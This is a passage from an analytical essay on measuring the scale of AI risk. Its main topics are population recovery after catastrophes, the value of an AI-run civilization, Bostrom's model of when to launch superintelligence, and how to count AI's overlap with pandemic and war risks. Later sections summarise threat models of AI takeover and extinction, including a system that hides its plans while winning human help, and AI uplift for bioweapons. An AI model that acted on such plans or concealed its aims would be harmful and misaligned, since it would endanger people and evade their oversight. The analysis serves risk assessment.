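Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of a 99% catastrophe would eventually rebuild the population. Alexandrie and Eden test this assumption with three economic models of how many children people have.

In the Malthusian model, the supply of natural resources limits population. A catastrophe leaves more land and other resources for each survivor, so people have larger families until the population recovers. In the second model, social norms determine family size. If half of humanity dies, the survivors have no reason to have more children than before, and the population stays at half of what it would have been. A catastrophe that kills 99% of people therefore eliminates 99% of the future population, and going from there to extinction adds only the last 1%, whereas Parfit thought this final step was the greater loss.

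In the third, the Barro-Becker model, economic effects can raise or lower birth rates. A shortage of workers raises wages, which lets people afford more children but also means they lose more income when they take time off work. With standard inputs, the population partly recovers from catastrophes that kill less than about 13% of people, while larger catastrophes cause a long-run drop in population that is bigger than the initial one. Alexandrie and Eden, who report these results, warn readers not to rely on the exact figures.

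They use these models to compare opportunities for a donor. Suppose governments already divide their money so that an extra dollar saves the same number of current lives whichever risk it is spent on. A longtermist should then favour the risk with the highest ratio of the share of lives lost in the long run to the share lost immediately. For extinction, the ratio is 1. For smaller disasters, it is below 1 if people recover, which gives extinction priority, but it can be 1 or more if they don't.

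A war that destroyed half the people and half the factories, houses and machines would leave each survivor as rich as before. In most economic models, birth rates would then have no reason to change, so the population would remain half as large as it would otherwise have been. Alexandrie and Eden imagine a donor using the same effect to raise the population permanently, by saving a life with bednets for $5,000 and adding $40,000 of capital, the average amount per person. If humanity would otherwise have 10²⁴ future lives, this would add 275 billion lives per $100, about a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for spending on biosecurity.

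Alexandrie and Eden do not take the figure of 275 billion lives literally, since it assumes that today's pattern of family decisions continues forever. It also depends on the estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. If there were only 30 billion future lives, the same $100 would add less than a hundredth of a life.

In 2026 a critic of the published version objected that donors can't buy protection against catastrophes of only one size. Money for pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of a mild epidemic, of one that kills a third of humanity and of one that kills everybody. This makes it harder to show either that work on smaller catastrophes is better than work on extinction or that extinction is uniquely important. The critic accepted that the objection doesn't affect the example of losing people and capital together.

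The starting assumption about governments is questionable for AI. If they spend too little on AI safety even for the sake of people alive now, extra work on it could be better than the ratio implies. Still, the models give longtermists a reason to count AI disasters that kill a large part of humanity, not only those that kill everyone.

### Whether the future would be good

A large future population makes extinction a large loss only if the lives in it would be good on balance. Greaves and MacAskill assume that people will, on average, have lives of significantly positive wellbeing. *Axiological Cluelessness* notes in support that people live longer than before, fewer children die of infectious diseases, and moral concern has gradually spread to more groups. But it questions whether anyone can extend such trends over millions of years. Experts' political and economic forecasts become little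 better than chance after about five years. The estimates also leave out animals, and perhaps other beings, whose suffering could outweigh human happiness.

The paper then considers someone who has no idea whether the distant future will be good or bad. This person should assign the same probability to a good future and an equally bad one, so the distant future's expected value is zero. Preventing extinction would still save the lives of people alive at the time, but the astronomical estimates of its value would disappear, and some global health charities would do more good per dollar.

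The calculation is extremely sensitive to small departures from complete ignorance about whether the future will be good. Let g be the probability that it will be, and suppose a bad future would be as bad as a good one would be good. The expected value is then 2g − 1 times the value of a good future. If g is 50%, the expected value is zero. If g is 50.5%, it is 1% of the value of a good future, which still amounts to 100 trillion of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. If g is 49.5%, it is equally large but negative, and preventing extinction would be harmful on balance.

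People and other agents usually try to make their own lives better, and few seek suffering for its own sake. This is some reason to put g, the probability that the future will be good, above 50%, but not at 100%. Someone who puts it at 75% should halve their estimate of the value of survival, a much smaller correction than the ones for background risk and population.

### What an AI-run civilization would be worth

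An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization behind unless another intelligent species evolved, but AI systems that took over the world might build their own. Sittler splits the value of the future into the chance that civilization survives, the number of beings who matter morally, and how good their lives are. An AI takeover would not necessarily reduce the chance of survival or the number of beings, and could increase them, but nobody knows how it would affect the quality of their lives.

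Suppose the AI-run future is worth a fraction k of the future humanity would otherwise have had. The long-term loss from a takeover is then a fraction 1 − k of the value of that future. The table applies this to a 10% risk of takeover.

| What follows a takeover | k | Expected loss, as a share of humanity's future |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems without any experiences, or no lasting civilization | 0 | 10% |
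| A civilization half as good as humanity's | 0.5 | 5% |
| One just as good | 1 | 0% |
| One as bad as humanity's would have been good | −1 | 20% |

If k is 0, the AI takeover is as bad for the long-term future as the asteroid. If k is 1, people alive now could still lose their lives or their freedom, but there is no longtermist loss. A population of happy digital minds might be larger than a human one, which would put k above 1. Thorstad notes that people who value such populations may want to focus on the development and safety of digital minds, even at the expense of future humans.

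The right figure depends on whether AI systems can have experiences, whether those experiences would be good, and which systems would take over. A system willing to disempower humanity might also care little about the wellbeing of other AI systems, so a takeover would probably be worse than a civilization of digital minds that people had planned.

An assessor who is unsure of k can average it in the same way as a probability. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the AI-run future has no value (k = 0), a 30% chance that it is half as good as humanity's would have been (k = 0.5) and a 10% chance that it is bad by half as much as humanity's would have been good (k = −0.5). The average is 0.1, so the loss from a takeover is 90% of the loss from extinction. A correction of that size hardly matters, though it could in a close comparison. With Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for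 engineered pandemics, and treating every AI catastrophe as a takeover, the two problems would be about equally large if k were 0.7. Asteroids, at one in a million, would be a larger problem than AI only if k were above 0.99999.

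## Counting the benefits of a good AI transition

The estimates for people alive now assumed lives of ordinary length, but safe AI might let people live much longer or better. An assessor therefore has to decide how much of AI's benefit to count toward the problem's scale.

### Three things to compare with

Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people now alive, and that if it doesn't, its medical advances give each of them 1,400 more years of life, compared with 40 if nobody ever builds it. The table shows how the scale of the problem depends on what counts as solving it.

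| World | Expected life years, people alive now | Difference from the present path |
|---|---|---|
| Present path: advanced AI with a 5% risk | 10.9 trillion | – |
| The same AI with no risk | 11.5 trillion | +0.57 trillion |
| No advanced AI | 0.33 trillion | −10.6 trillion |

If solving the problem means making the same AI safe, the problem is worth 0.57 trillion life years. If it means having no advanced AI, solving it would do enormous harm on these assumptions. People who count expected deaths often compare against a third case, in which today's world continues unchanged. No policy could bring that about, because even without advanced AI, medicine would keep improving and other dangers might grow.

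A more demanding comparison is with the best transition anyone could achieve. Suppose that on the present path only half of humanity would get the life-extending treatments. Removing the risk would then add about 0.3 trillion life years, while removing the risk and giving everyone the treatments would add 5.9 trillion, about 20 times as much. 80,000 Hours refers to this broader goal when it speaks of making "the future of AI go well" as well as addressing the risks.

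A benefit of AI belongs in the scale of a problem only if work on that problem changes whether, when or how well the benefit arrives. Safety research that removed the 5% risk would get credit for 0.57 trillion life years, not all 11.5 trillion, because the benefits had a 95% chance of coming anyway. A campaign for fair access to treatments would get credit for the extra people who received them. A campaign to pause AI would get credit for any risk it removed, minus whatever people lost by waiting. Translation will get cheaper next year whatever safety researchers do, so that benefit adds nothing to the scale of their problem.

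Toby Ord's point that total existential risk ignores a technology's benefits, which the EA Forum entry illustrates with AI, is easy to put in numbers. Suppose AI poses a 10% risk, and a future with safe AI would be twice as good as one without it. Building AI raises total risk by up to 10 percentage points, but it also raises the expected value of the future by 80%, since 90% of 2 is 1.8. In general, if the future is worth V without AI and B with safe AI, a risk of p is worth taking when

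p < 1 − V/B

With a 10% risk, B only has to be about 11% larger than V. Total risk is still a good measure for comparing projects that make AI safer without giving up its benefits, but it is a poor measure for deciding whether to build AI at all.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to people alive now. He prefers to compare AI development to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do, because about 170,000 people already die every day and everyone alive will die eventually.

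His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine keeps everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of that age in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that chance forever would live for about another 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

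(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

The general version uses the yearly chance of death before and after the launch, m₀ and m₁, and the quality of life before and after, q₀ and q₁. The launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life and didn't improve its quality, the limit would be 33%.

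The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years count as only about 33 and 40 years as about 18, so the limit falls to 44%. Bostrom also considers people who gain less from each extra year the longer they live, noting that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them.

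These limits assume that waiting can't make the launch safer. Bostrom then assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed fraction every year. The table gives the wait that maximizes the life expectancy of people alive now, without discounting.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
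| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The original table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years for the top right entry. A reader who rebuilt the model for the paper's online discussion found that the formula gives about 31.4.

Very fast safety progress favours a short wait because the job is soon done, and very slow progress favours no wait because little improves. The formula behind the table amounts to a stopping rule. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for a cut of 10% a year), people should wait until the risk has dropped to

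(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If waiting cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the deaths during another year of waiting offset the benefit of the extra safety once the risk falls to 18.6%. Somebody who starts with a 20% risk therefore waits only eight months and then accepts almost a one in five chance that everyone dies.

This result depends on a death rate that is much too high for short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant chance of death, Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. That would mean 205 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day come to only 62 million a year, or about 0.76%. The true rate is lower because most people alive now are not yet old. With 0.76% in the formula, the acceptable risk falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The exact wait would be somewhat shorter, because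 people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The 97% limit doesn't change, because it depends only on total life expectancy.

### When to pause

Safety progress may also be uneven. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers build a system capable enough to be dangerous but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their research. In his illustrative schedule, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, then 5% or 10%, and eventually 2%.

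If such a system is five years away and the risk is 20% today, the best pause after it arrives is about four to nine months. If people could also speed up the five years of development, they would do best to skip them entirely, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this pattern of fast development followed by a pause before launch.

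The case for hurrying rests on the guess that safety research becomes several times more productive once the system exists. It also assumes that somebody would pause at that point. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but he puts current leads at only a few months. A longer pause would need government involvement, and he lists many ways it could go wrong. For example, work might move to less careful countries or into the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

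Tests can make a pause more useful, because developers can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In a version of the model where tests are good at spotting only very dangerous systems, testing raises the value of the outcome by up to 3.6%, sometimes with an earlier launch and sometimes with a later one. The gain depends on whether decision-makers respond to bad results.

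### Higher stakes and costlier delay

Longer lives increase the number of life years at risk from AI, and they also change how much people lose if AI is slowed down to reduce that risk. If people have an average of 40 years left, a 5% chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion of them is an expected loss of about 16 billion life years. If they have 1,400 years left, the expected loss is 574 billion. Safety work that removes risk without slowing AI down is therefore worth 35 times as much.

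But if we count longer lives as a benefit of AI, delay also causes a loss. If AI would not extend anyone's life, the people who die during a delay would have died anyway. If it would give them 1,400 years each, a year's delay would deprive about 60 million people of that chance. That is a loss of 84 billion life years, as much as the expected loss from a 0.7 percentage point risk to everybody.

A one-year delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 4% is still worthwhile, though not by much. A five-year delay would have to remove about 3.7 percentage points, or nearly three quarters of the 5% risk. A delay of more than about seven years would lose more than removing the entire risk would gain. If the risk were 20%, removing less than a fifth of it would justify a five-year delay.

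An assessor has to use the same lifespan when estimating the harm from an AI catastrophe and the harm from a pause. Someone who uses 1,400 years to argue that AI risk is enormous, and 40 years to argue that a pause does no harm, counts AI's benefits only when they support a pause. The opposite mistake is to count the people who would die during a pause while valuing everyone else's lives at 40 years in a catastrophe.

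In the longtermist framing, a short delay loses almost none of the total benefit. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing that future by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point, ignoring other dangers during the wait. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this perspective if they made humanity safer. The 2026 paper leaves the question of timing for future generations to later work.

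### What people want besides a long life

Many readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and that AI might help people understand the world better than they do now. He thought the desire for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis of existential risk that the paper had set aside.

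That last reply seems too quick. Even on a view that counts only living people, those who want humanity to continue lose something if it goes extinct. Oliver Habryka made much the same point, arguing that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. He also worried that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a small chance of immortality; in the simple model, a 3% chance would have been enough.

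Bostrom answered that voters and governments behave more as if they cared only about living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever exist. People may still care somewhat about future generations, which is consistent with his answer, and even limited concern makes a large difference. The reader who rebuilt the model tested a case in which people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

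In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the analysis never mentions consent. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Consent mainly limits who may take such a gamble. But if most people would refuse it, that is also evidence that simply counting years overstates how much they value a very long life.

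Another reader noticed that this arithmetic treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not. He also said he did not endorse the purely person-affecting view but thought it worth working out as one part of a fuller moral view.

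### Who would get the extra years

An average of 1,400 years could hide great inequality. If only 10% of people got the treatments and everyone else kept their 40 years, the average would still be 176 years, and the launch would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%. But the launch could only shorten the life expectancy of the other 90%. If only 3,000 billionaires benefited, as one reader feared, the launch would raise the average only if the risk were below about 0.001%.

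Bostrom considers a different inequality, between people with more to lose and people with less. The old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch, because they have fewer good years ahead of them. A *prioritarian*, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore favour launching sooner. But this conclusion depends on the worst off getting the treatments, and the paper sets aside most questions about who would benefit.

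A person who thinks 70 years is a full life would see much less to gain, and would want a later launch to protect the young. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age may seem unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of their remaining year for excellent health.

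### Other ways to live longer

Superintelligence might not be the only way to defeat ageing. Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested ordinary longevity research, smarter human scientists, and cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity or cryonics would favour waiting longer to build superintelligence. He thought existing preservation methods might work, but that few people want them. He also thought longevity research has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

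Slower aging could have a large effect on when it is best to launch advanced AI. Bostrom calculates that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than 10 years would now. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality falls to its post-AI level before the launch. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it grows to almost 15 years.

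The paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, as one reader complained, even though much of the case for hurrying depends on its being unlikely. If there were another route to long life, a catastrophe would still take 1,400 years of life from everyone, so the scale of the risk would stay high. But a delay would do much less harm, because people could get those years without waiting for superintelligence.

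### Surviving and flourishing

Someone who counts future generations has little reason to worry about a few years' delay, but must ask how good the future would be if humanity survived. In the essay series *Better Futures*, partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that the quality of that future matters at least as much as survival.

Let S be the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, whether by extinction or by an AI takeover. Let F be the average value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss, as a fraction of the best future it could realistically achieve. The expected value of the future is S × F. MacAskill illustrates this with an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which are close to his own views. Raising S to 100% would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Raising F to 100% would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much. Raising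 F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk of a near-total loss.

In general, the ratio between the two scales is

S(1 − F) ÷ [(1 − S)F]

With an S of 99% and an F of 1%, the ratio is about 9,800. The two problems are equally large when S equals F, for example if humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 80% of its potential. Pessimism about AI changes the ratio less than optimism about how the future goes after survival does. If S were only 66%, roughly what the average AI safety leader expects, and F were still 10%, the ratio would be about 17.

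A future can have a low F without being miserable. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any time, with hardly any war or suffering, and argue that even this could fall far short. It might be tiny compared with a civilization spread across the galaxy, or people might treat digital minds as property even though those minds have interests. People might also misunderstand what makes a life good and fill the future with beings that feel constant bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, or the reverse.

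One mistake of this kind could lose most of the future's value even if everything else went well. The essays therefore treat that value as the product of many factors. With ten factors, a future that scored 80% on each would achieve only about 11% of its potential.

The warning is plausible, but multiplying the factors can exaggerate how much value is lost. With 200 independent factors at 80% each, the future would be worth less than a billionth of a billionth of the best one, and nearly any work to improve it would seem more important than preventing extinction. Factors between zero and one also can't produce a future worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread animal suffering to other planets. MacAskill acknowledges such dangers and tentatively gives suffering four to ten times the weight of happiness, but he focuses on making good futures better because he expects missed opportunities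 to be more common.

The definition of value also implies that if the common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. They add that someone could hope for such a gamble and still think it wrong to take it on other people's behalf. A reader who wouldn't even hope for it probably has a higher F in mind.

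F often makes no difference when comparing AI with other extinction risks. If surviving futures are worth only a tenth of what they could be, preventing an AI catastrophe and preventing an asteroid impact are both worth only a tenth as much. But a world that only just escapes an AI catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average, and saving it may be worth less than F implies.

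F matters when someone chooses between kinds of work on AI. Preventing an AI takeover raises S. MacAskill suggests other work to raise F, including stopping a few people from concentrating power, giving AI systems good values as well as a willingness to accept correction, and deciding how to treat digital beings and divide up resources in space. He wants to reach a state from which people can work out what the best future would be, rather than plan a perfect society now.

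The scales of survival and flourishing don't add up to the scale of the whole problem. With an S of 80% and an F of 10%, the present path is worth 8% of the best future, so a perfect transition would add the other 92%. Solving survival alone adds 2%, and solving flourishing alone adds 72%. The remaining 18% comes only from solving both, because the extra futures in which we survive are worth much more if they are also good.

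Greater scale alone doesn't make flourishing the better problem to work on. If the ratio is 36, a given amount of spending does as much good on flourishing as on survival when it closes 1/36 as large a share of the gap. Work on flourishing may not achieve even that, because later generations could undo today's improvements or might have made them anyway. MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to the argument, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

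## Counting AI's effect on other catastrophic risks

AI could change the chance of disasters that people usually assess as separate problems, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. If AI makes a pandemic more likely, an assessor has to decide whether to count the extra risk under AI, pandemics or both.

### Risk factors

A risk factor raises the probability of catastrophe from other sources. In *The Precipice*, Ord measures a factor's size by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor dropped from its present level to its minimum.

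In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord applies this to war between great powers. He guesses that ruling out such a war for the next century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, the threat of war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. An asteroid impact is a direct risk, meaning it could destroy humanity's future by itself, but it contributes far less. The two contributions are comparable because both measure how far total risk would fall if the danger disappeared.

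Ord told the writer Andy Fitch that people tend to divide existential risks into silos and treat anyone working on broader problems as doing something else. The idea of a risk factor corrects this, but Ord also calls it dangerous, because people could use it to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Better education, for example, might lower existential risk a little, but so might almost anything else that is good for society.

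A factor matters most when it acts on a large risk. Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets at one in a million and the risk from engineered pandemics at 3%. Multiplying the first by five would add 0.0004 percentage points, while raising the second by a tenth would add 0.3. Ord is also wary of scenarios that require two rare disasters at once. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000.

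The line between direct risks and risk factors is not sharp. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum discussion, points out that probability alone can't separate them. If war makes a pandemic more likely, then learning that a pandemic has happened also makes it more likely that there was a war:

P(pandemic | war) > P(pandemic) exactly when P(war | pandemic) > P(war)

Some disasters can be both a direct risk and a risk factor. A pandemic could end civilization by itself, or it could kill so many people that a later war ended it. In the second case, the war looks like the direct risk only because it came last. One reply in the discussion was that causes differ from correlations, and that what counts as a factor depends on what someone is trying to change. For example, someone working on biosecurity treats war as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear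 war may treat bioterrorism as one.

### How AI could make other disasters more likely

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how AI far less capable than humans could raise existential risk. AI might give malicious people access to biological techniques that only specialists can use today. It might also spread misinformation that makes people less willing to accept vaccines or quarantine, making any pandemic more damaging.

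Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen considered rivalry between states especially important because it affects five of the six sources of risk on their map. A race to build better AI could distract governments from other dangers, encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and make a war with nuclear or biological weapons more likely. AI might also make cyberattacks easier, which would raise tension further. If AI helped one nuclear power uncover another's secrets, a first strike might be more tempting.

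AI could also weaken the institutions that respond to disasters. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention political polarization, corporate lobbying, and surveillance that could keep a repressive government in power indefinitely. Ord's example is mass unemployment, which might lead distressed countries to adopt radical new ideologies.

The map contains no probabilities, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call any ranking based on the number of arrows "speculative at best". They also mostly left out AI's benefits, though they expected AI to be a powerful tool against many of the same dangers.

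*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) estimates about a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100, a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 1% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe due to great-power war. If AI raised that last risk by a fifth, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

But the model leaves out the effects of tension that never leads to war, which may be where AI matters most. Poppinfresh was unsure whether tension raises or lowers risk overall. Tension makes cooperation harder and speeds up weapons development, but it also encourages countries to build defences and try different policies, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

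RAND, an American research organization, looked at six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded in November 2025 that none was likely to trigger one directly. Leaders usually try to contain crises, and nuclear deterrence and human oversight also restrain them. This is a reason to assume that AI raises the risk of great-power war only slightly, though even a small increase could outweigh every natural risk.

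### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The best numerical evidence concerns epidemics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates under different assumptions about AI capabilities and safeguards.

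| Assumption | Median expert's probability for one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added.

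Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that models from three companies now outperform human experts on the test.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, conducted after o3 had passed the test. The median estimate was again 0.3% a year, even though the survey asked about a slightly broader event that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the risk is now 1.5% a year. The panels were different, but the result suggests that people gave the test more weight as a hypothetical than they did once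 a model had passed it.

The later survey accompanied a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from summer 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

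After the forecasters saw this result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet-only group. The null result is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026, but the survey shows that forecasters expect a large gain in novices' skill to produce a smaller increase in risk.

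None of these figures measures AI's whole contribution. Forecasters had already allowed for some chance that AI would become more helpful to attackers, so the 0.3% is not the risk in a world without AI.

The figures are also of little use for estimating extinction risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, models a case in which AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The added deaths would equal about 2% of malaria's annual toll, and less than 1% of the annual expected deaths from a 0.38% chance of extinction spread over 20 years.

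Epidemics therefore contribute a great deal to the scale of AI risk only if some could be far worse than average. Suppose AI raised the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% for a century, adding about 1.2 epidemics. To add 2 percentage points of existential risk, about one in 60 of these would have to end in existential catastrophe. This seems high for epidemics like those in the past, since even the Black Death killed only about a tenth of the world's people. It might not be too high if AI also helped people create much worse pathogens, but neither survey estimated this effect.

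### When AI is the attacker

An AI system might also cause one of these disasters deliberately. In 2025, a RAND team studied whether a system that set out to kill everyone could succeed, leaving aside whether any system would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested it on scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

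The team concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if AI launched every warhead in the world. They considered engineered pathogens a plausible extinction threat, but the attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000. The team also concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, although a deliberate release of much more powerful greenhouse gases could.

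To cause extinction, the system would need to aim for it, control the necessary physical systems, win people's help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed. The team thought all of this would be immensely hard but could not rule it out, and it gave no probability.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system that had taken control would not need advanced weapons and could take as long as it liked to kill everyone. If so, the difficulty of killing everyone quickly is weak evidence about the danger after a takeover. RAND's analysis is more informative about systems that are still competing with people for control.

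In either case, an extinction caused by an AI system using a pathogen would be both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines existential AI risk broadly enough to include any such "AI-mediated" outcome, so adding AI-enabled pandemics to an estimate that uses this definition would count them twice. Carlsmith's estimate covers only power-seeking systems, so an assessor who wants to include pandemics that people cause with AI's help has to add them.

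### Solving the double-counting problem

Suppose engineered pandemics would pose a 1% existential risk this century without AI but pose a 3% risk with it, and that AI takeover poses a further 5% risk. The total is about 8%, or slightly less if the two risks are independent.

Removing AI's contribution would eliminate the 5 points from takeover and 2 of the 3 points from pandemics, so the AI problem has a scale of 7 points. Removing engineered pandemics would eliminate all 3 points from pandemics, so that problem has a scale of 3. The two scales add up to 10, although the total risk is only 8, because both include the 2 points from AI-enabled pandemics.

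Both figures are correct. An AI-enabled pandemic needs capable AI and a dangerous pathogen, so removing either would prevent it. Someone deciding whether to work on AI should count all 7 points if their work could remove them, and someone deciding whether to work on pandemics should count all 3.

The figures are misleading as shares of a total. Dividing each by 8 would attribute 88% of the risk to AI and 38% to pandemics, which adds up to 125%. A foundation that solved both problems would remove only 8 points, because solving one shrinks the other, as with loss of control and power concentration. Solving pandemics would remove 1 more point if AI had already been solved, and solving AI would remove 5 more if pandemics had been solved first. Ord makes the same point about risk factors, whose contributions overlap and so don't have to add up to the whole.

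There are several ways to make the figures add up.

| Method | AI | Pandemics | AI-enabled pandemics, listed separately | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each problem alone | 7 | 3 | – | 10 |
| Assign the overlap to AI | 7 | 1 | – | 8 |
| Assign the overlap to pandemics | 5 | 3 | – | 8 |
| Split the overlap equally | 6 | 2 | – | 8 |
| Score the joint problem separately | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Assigning the overlap to one problem is simple, and it works well if nearly all the useful measures belong to that problem's field. But it undercounts the value of work on the other problem. Suppose better screening of DNA orders would prevent half of the AI-enabled pandemics and a quarter of the rest, removing 1.25 percentage points of risk. If the whole overlap had been assigned to AI, a biosecurity assessor who looked only at the remaining 1 point would credit screening with removing 0.25 points.

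An equal split matches the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the effect of solving each problem over every order in which people might solve them. Solving AI removes 7 points if it happens first and 5 if it happens second, an average of 6. This average is reasonable for describing shares of the total in a report or chart, but it's less useful to a donor because no project would remove exactly 6 points by solving AI.

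Scoring the joint problem separately is usually best for choosing projects. The screening measure removes 1 of the 2 points from AI-enabled pandemics and 0.25 of the 1 point from other pandemics, for a total of 1.25 points without overlap. An assessor would score safeguards that stop AI models from helping attackers against the same 2 points, but not against the risk from other pandemics. However, this method requires three probabilities instead of two, and the probability of an AI-enabled existential pandemic is the least certain of them.

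Even then, the combined benefit of two projects may not equal the sum of their separate benefits. If model safeguards and DNA screening would each independently prevent half of AI-enabled pandemics, together they would prevent three quarters, or 1.5 points rather than 2. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking about both kinds of protection together. Its figures estimate their combined effect, but not how much each field would contribute.

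### When AI lowers other risks

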